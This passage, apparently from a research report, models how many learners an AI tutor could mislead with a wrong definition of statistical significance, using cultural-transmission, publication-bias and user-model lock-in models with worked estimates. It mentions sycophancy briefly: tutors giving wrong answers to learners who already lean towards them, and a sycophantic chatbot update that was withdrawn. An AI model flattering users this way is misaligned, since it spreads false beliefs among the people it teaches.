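| Journals retracted flawed papers | Remove retracted papers from the sources the tutor searches | Strong that authors keep using retracted work; removal is a direct remedy but untested here |
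| RetractoBot emailed authors who had cited retracted papers | Message former users, and repair the tutor for new ones | Strong that the emails had no large effect on citations in the first year; weak for learners' beliefs |
| Campaigns told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs | Send everyone a short message that gives the right answer as well as the wrong one | Strong that parents changed what they did; weak for beliefs learned at school |
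| New guidelines reversed the advice on peanuts | Give teachers a correction simple enough to pass on accurately | Moderate: doctors knew of the guidelines but often applied them only in part, in a survey with a 5% response rate |
| Refutation texts corrected misconceptions in science | Have the tutor state the false claim, say that it is false and explain what is true | Strong for printed texts soon after reading; less certain after months or in conversation |

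## Models of error spread and an estimate for an AI tutor

Messaging former users to correct a false lesson involves some loss of privacy. Whether the correction justifies that loss depends on how many learners believed the lesson and whether that number will fall on its own. Neither is known for a real AI tutor, but mathematical models can show which facts would settle the question. Researchers have built such models for three similar problems: a teacher whom a whole group copies, a false claim that scientists come to accept, and a language model that learns from the people it advises.

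### One teacher for a whole group

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman (1981), in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, treated beliefs and skills much as biologists treat genes. A variant arises in one person and either spreads as others copy it or dies out. They compared learning from parents, peers and teachers. A single teacher can change a culture quickly and leaves little variety in it, because every pupil copies the same person. Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino (2002), in *Semes and Genes in Africa*, put leaders, television and the internet in the same one-to-many category, and added that this kind of teaching was rare in the past.

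*Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation* (Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman, 2011) tested the idea in a simplified model. A group has a fixed number of members, one of whom is the teacher. At each step a child is born and copies the teacher, and then another member dies at random. When the teacher dies, another member takes over.

A new belief that starts with the teacher in a group of 25 has a 52% chance of eventually reaching everybody. One that starts with any other member has a 2% chance, compared with 4% in a group without a teacher, where each child copies a random member. When a teacher's belief does reach everybody, it takes about four generations on average, compared with 24 in the group without a teacher.

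Over the long run, though, the group with a teacher doesn't change its beliefs more often. If every member comes up with one new belief per generation, the expected number that will eventually take over is:

with a teacher: 0.52 + (24 × 0.02) = 1

without a teacher: 25 × 0.04 = 1

The teacher's ideas replace everyone else's, but the total stays the same unless the teacher has more new ideas than other people do. In Aoki and colleagues' example, a teacher with twice as many raises the total to 1.52. A language model that invented false claims more often than people do would be such a teacher.

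That calculation assumes that all beliefs are equally easy to keep. *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission* (Seki and Ihara, 2012) models beliefs that differ in how likely they are to last. When new beliefs were on average less likely to last than old ones, each had a 2.9% chance of taking over a group with a teacher and a 2.4% chance in a group without one. When new beliefs were on average more likely to last, the chances were 5.7% with a teacher and 22.5% without. Relying on one teacher therefore made the group worse at selecting beliefs, since it adopted the less lasting ones slightly more often and the more lasting ones much less often.

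A school system is far more complicated than these groups, and Aoki and colleagues warn that their numbers are useful only for comparing ways of learning. Pupils also have books, parents and other teachers, and a developer can correct an AI tutor at any time. But language models are replaced in a similar way to the group's teacher, because a new model learns from text written partly by people who learned from the old one.

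### False claims that scientists accept

A tutor may also teach an error because specialists believe it, as they once believed that humans have 48 chromosomes. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, model how specialists can come to believe an error even when every researcher reports honestly. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly and publish all the results that support it, but only some of those that don't. Readers update their belief after each paper without allowing for unpublished results. Testing stops when belief is high enough for the field to treat the claim as fact, or low enough to reject it.

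Suppose 1,000 teams test a false claim, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. Fifty teams get a positive result and publish it. The other 950 get a negative result, and if 10% of them publish, readers see 50 papers for the claim and 95 against.

A reader who thinks all results are published should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 12 for each positive paper (60% ÷ 5%) and divide them by about 2.4 for each negative one (95% ÷ 40%). One positive paper counts as much as nearly three negative ones. There are fewer than two negative papers for each positive one, so the reader's belief in the false claim tends to rise as papers accumulate. If 20% of the negative results were published instead, there would be 190 negative papers, almost four for each positive one, and the reader's belief would tend to fall.

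In simulations by Nissen and colleagues, a false claim tested this way was usually accepted as fact unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. With tests that detect 80% of real effects, many false claims were still accepted when this relative publication rate was below 20% or 30%, depending on how much evidence the field demanded. Real rates can be lower. Of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 38 were positive, and 37 of those were published as positive. Only three of the 24 negative studies were published as negative, while another five were published as if they were positive.

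Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim does not solve the problem, because if the average paper pushes belief the wrong way, more papers push it further. In the model, publishing more negative results helped, especially for claims close to acceptance. Journals may already do this to some extent, because a negative result is more surprising when most people believe the claim.

Real scientists don't update their beliefs by formula. They may allow for unpublished results or lose interest before a claim is settled, and an accepted falsehood may eventually conflict with other facts. But the model fits part of the chromosome story, in which the Swedish group that kept counting 46 didn't publish the result. The model doesn't explain the wrong definition of statistical significance, because no experiment tests a definition.

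### A loop between users and models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a language model and its users learn from each other. In its mathematical model, people repeatedly measure some quantity, with random errors, and combine their measurements with the language model's estimate, which is itself based on what all the users believe. Each side treats the other's view as new evidence, even though that view partly repeats its own, so both count the same evidence twice and become confident too quickly.

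Let λ₁ be the weight that the language model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the language model's. With N − 1 people and one language model, the group settles on a false value if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Otherwise it settles on the truth. For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to lock in a false value. Lock-in still isn't certain for a chatbot with a billion users. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to a view that comes from a larger group. The loop also can't start if the language model doesn't learn from its users, since λ₁ is then zero.

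The result is less alarming than it sounds in one respect, because "false" here means anything other than exactly right, and the group may end up close to the truth. But it may also be too optimistic, because everyone in the model keeps collecting their own evidence, while a student who asks a tutor what "significant" means usually has none.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised their views. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano played both the people and the authority. The four topics were matters of opinion from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the group ended up near one extreme. Since one model played every part, its tendencies may explain some of the agreement. The topics also had no clearly right answer, so the simulation cannot show a group converging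 on a factual error.

The evidence from real users is mixed. The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety took a downward turn at all three of the switches to a newer model version that they could study. Over the whole period, however, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of new versions on variety was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two.

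Qiu and colleagues are not certain why the drops occurred, and call for randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Even a confirmed drop would show that users were writing about a narrower range of ideas, not that they believed anything false. For now, the work is a reason to watch for a feedback loop between tutors and learners, but it provides no rate to use in an estimate.

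### How many learners would believe the error

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how many people an AI tutor misleads. Suppose N learners ask about a topic each month, the tutor teaches it wrongly to a share *e* of them, uptake is *u*, and the developer repairs the tutor after T months. If different learners ask each month and nobody forgets, then:

believers at repair = N × e × u × T

Suppose the tutor wrongly defines statistical significance as the probability that a result is due to chance. If N is 100,000, *e* is 0.05 and T is seven months, the tutor explains the term to 700,000 learners and gives 35,000 of them the wrong definition. The number who believe it when the repair comes is 12,250 if uptake is 0.35 and 29,750 if uptake is 0.85.

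N is a guess, but a plausible one. At the peak of the school year, Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework, or about two billion a month. One in 20,000 of those messages would be enough to reach N if each came from a different learner asking about significance.

The error rate is also a guess. Reviewers found factual errors in 0.14% of the drafts in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, and errors, more broadly defined, in 7% of the comments in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* Both figures are averages over many exercises. The rate on a single topic could be anything from zero to 100%, and nobody appears to have measured it for this definition on a current model.

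The two values for uptake come from the statistics chatbot that Li and colleagues programmed to make errors. Learners who saw the errors scored about 35 percentage points lower on the practice problems, so about 35 in every 100 gave a wrong answer when they would otherwise have been right. This gives the lower value. Learners had a 15% chance of reporting an error, and the higher value assumes that they believed it the other 85% of the time.

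A learner can fail to report an error without believing it, so the true uptake is probably well below 0.85. It could even be below 0.35, because a wrong answer during a study session may not become a lasting belief. In one of the experiments with an invented disease, 45% of the errors an AI had caused remained after the AI was removed. If the same share remained here, uptake would be about 0.16, and the estimate would fall to about 5,500.

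Uptake also varies from learner to learner. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) examines people who used a chatbot for assignments in game theory and Python programming. They copied its answers more often as they worked through the problems, and a group of heavy copiers did much of the copying.

This variation matters if the learners most likely to receive a wrong answer are also the most likely to believe it, which sycophancy could easily cause. Suppose half the learners ask a neutral question, with an error rate of 1% and an uptake of 0.35. The other half already lean towards the wrong definition, and they have an error rate of 9% and an uptake of 0.85. Using the averages, 5% and 0.6, gives 21,000 believers after seven months. Calculating the two halves separately gives 28,000, a third more.

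Many of those 28,000 people would have believed the wrong definition anyway. The formula also counts people who would otherwise have learned it from a book. Most introductory psychology textbooks get statistical significance wrong, so a tutor that was right 95% of the time could reduce the total number of people who misunderstand the term while still misleading thousands.

### Rare and constant errors, quick and slow repairs

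In the next table, N stays at 100,000 and the other inputs vary. Five days is about how long OpenAI took to withdraw its sycophantic update in 2025, and six years is the minimum time an approved textbook typically stayed in Texas schools. The lower number in each cell is for an uptake of 0.35, and the higher one is for 0.85.

| Share of learners taught the error | Repair after five days | Repair after seven months | Repair after six years |
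|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6–14 | 245–595 | 2,520–6,120 |
| 5% | 290–710 | 12,250–29,750 | 126,000–306,000 |
| 100% | 5,800–14,200 | 245,000–595,000 | 2.5–6.1 million |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs with the widest range of plausible values matter most. Across the table, uptake changes the result by a factor of 2.4, repair time by a factor of 432 and the error rate by a factor of 1,000. Knowing how often the tutor makes the error and how long the developer takes to fix it would therefore improve the estimate much more than a better measurement of uptake.

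The most extreme results are less likely than the table suggests, because a frequent error is usually easier to find. Suppose one misled learner in 1,000 complains, and the developer repairs the tutor after ten complaints. By then, the tutor will have given about 10,000 people the wrong definition. This takes three days if the tutor makes the error every time, and more than eight years if it makes the error in 0.1% of cases. In both cases, between 3,500 and 8,500 learners end up believing the error.

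So if a developer relies on complaints to find errors, the number of people misled depends on how readily learners complain and hardly at all on how common the error is. If students' textbooks contain the same wrong definition as the tutor, students may not complain at all, and the error could last far longer than six years, as it has in textbooks.

### After the repair

The formula stops at the repair, but believers can still pass the error on. Let *r* be the number of new people whom the average believer convinces each month. Let *k* be the share of believers who lose the belief each month, because they forget it, work out the truth or read a correction. After *t* months:

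believers = believers at repair × (1 + r − k)ᵗ

The estimate starts with 12,250 believers on the day of the repair, and 2% of the remaining believers lose the belief each month. If nobody passes it on, about 3,600 believers remain after five years. If each believer convinces an average of 0.01 people a month, or one person in about eight years, 6,700 remain. If the average is 0.03, there are 22,300, nearly twice as many as at the start.

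The number of believers therefore shrinks if *r* is below *k* and grows if *r* is above it. The same threshold appears in the study of epidemics, from which Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman borrowed some of their methods (Ram, Liberman and Feldman, 2019). With a *k* of 0.02, people hold the belief for an average of 50 months, and it spreads if each believer convinces more than one other person in that time.

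This gives a testable meaning to "entrenched". An error is entrenched if, once its source has stopped teaching it, believers still convince new people at least as fast as existing believers drop out. Growth can't go on for ever, because believers gradually run out of people to convince. If each attempt is equally likely to reach anyone in the population, the number of believers levels off when their share of it reaches:

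1 − k/r

With an *r* of 0.03 and a *k* of 0.02, that is one-third of the population.

An error that falls short of the threshold can last for decades. If *k* exceeds *r* by only 0.001, the number of believers takes about 58 years to halve, so the error would still be entrenched in the broader sense of staying widespread.

Other sources can keep an error common even when *r* is well below *k*. Suppose that textbooks create 1,000 new believers a month and that *k* exceeds *r* by 0.01. The number of believers settles at 1,000 ÷ 0.01, or 100,000, regardless of what the tutor teaches. Patching the tutor would keep it from adding believers, but only better textbooks could reduce the total.

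Researchers need only the difference between *r* and *k* to find out whether an error is entrenched, and they could get it from two surveys. If the first finds 10,000 believers after the repair and the second finds 8,900 a year later, the number is falling by about 1% a month. They would have to leave out people who had since learned the error from another source, which is difficult because people don't reliably report where they learned things. *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers* (Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews about spear hunting among the Chabu of Ethiopia. Eighty percent of 50 adult men said they had learned from their fathers, but only 14% of 28 adolescents mentioned theirs. The adults may have named the person their culture expects to teach.

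The rates *r* and *k* probably also depend on how often the tutor makes the error. If the error is rare, classmates who asked the same tutor will usually contradict a believer who repeats it, which makes the believer less persuasive and more likely to reconsider. An error the tutor makes every time could therefore cross the threshold when a rarer error about the same definition would fade.

### How long false beliefs last

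There is no direct evidence yet on *k* for something learned from an AI tutor. Microsoft (2025) notes in a report for educators that there are no long-term data on how generative AI affects learning, and few studies in schools. The experiments with faulty chatbots ended within a study session or soon afterwards.

*Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024) compares students who learned from a chatbot, a search engine or books. The chatbot users understood the key concepts as well as the others, but remembered them less well in the long term than those who used books. If false statements fade in the same way, an error from a chatbot may have a higher *k* than the same error from a textbook. But the students were learning true concepts, and a misconception that feels natural can come back after a learner has forgotten where it came from. For example, someone who has forgotten the definition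 of significance may well guess the wrong one when asked.

In the 2002 survey on p values, every student and 80% of the methods teachers made at least one mistake. These results allow a very rough estimate of how quickly people lose such mistakes. If all the teachers had shared the students' mistakes 20 years earlier, 20% of them had since lost them, a net loss of about 0.1% a month. At that rate, half of the people who held the mistaken beliefs would still hold them after about 60 years.

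This figure is probably too low for ordinary learners. Methods teachers work with p values and keep seeing the wrong definition in books, so the figure measures loss after new mistakes have replaced some of the old ones. Most students never think about the subject again and may forget it within months. The teachers were also different people from the students, so they may have started with fewer or more mistakes. Still, the calculation shows that years of professional contact with a subject may not remove an error.

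Some other misconceptions, such as those about the seasons, can survive college courses. But nobody tracks the thousands of wrong dates and formulas that pupils forget after an exam, so the average *k* for a tutor's errors could be much higher than in the well-known cases.

Forgetting matters little if the repair comes quickly. If 2% of believers forget the error each month and nobody passes it on, the estimate for a seven-month delay falls only from 12,250 to about 11,500. For a six-year delay, it falls from 126,000 to about 67,000, because many of the early believers have forgotten the error before the repair.

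### Which inputs are guesses

| Input | Value in the examples | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| N, learners a month | 100,000 | Guess, compatible with ChatGPT's traffic |
| *e*, error rate | 5%, varied from 0.1% to 100% | Guess; audits of other tasks found 0.14% and 7% |
| *u*, uptake | 0.35 to 0.85 | One experiment, during a study session |
| T, months until repair | 7, varied from five days to six years | Guess; the range comes from one chatbot update and from textbooks |
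| *r*, people convinced per believer per month | 0 to 0.03 | Guess |
| *k*, monthly loss of belief | 0.02 | Guess |

A developer could replace several of these guesses with measurements. It could get N from its logs, *e* from repeated testing, and the length of past repairs from its records. Measuring uptake and *k* would require follow-up tests of learners, and measuring *r* would require information about people who may never have used the tutor.

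The inputs nobody has measured become more important with time. In the seven-month example, *r* and *k* make little difference on the day of the repair. Ten years later, with *k* at 0.02, the original 12,250 believers would have become about 1,100 if *r* is zero and about 40,000 if *r* is 0.03. This 37-fold difference is far larger than the 2.4-fold difference between the two values for uptake.
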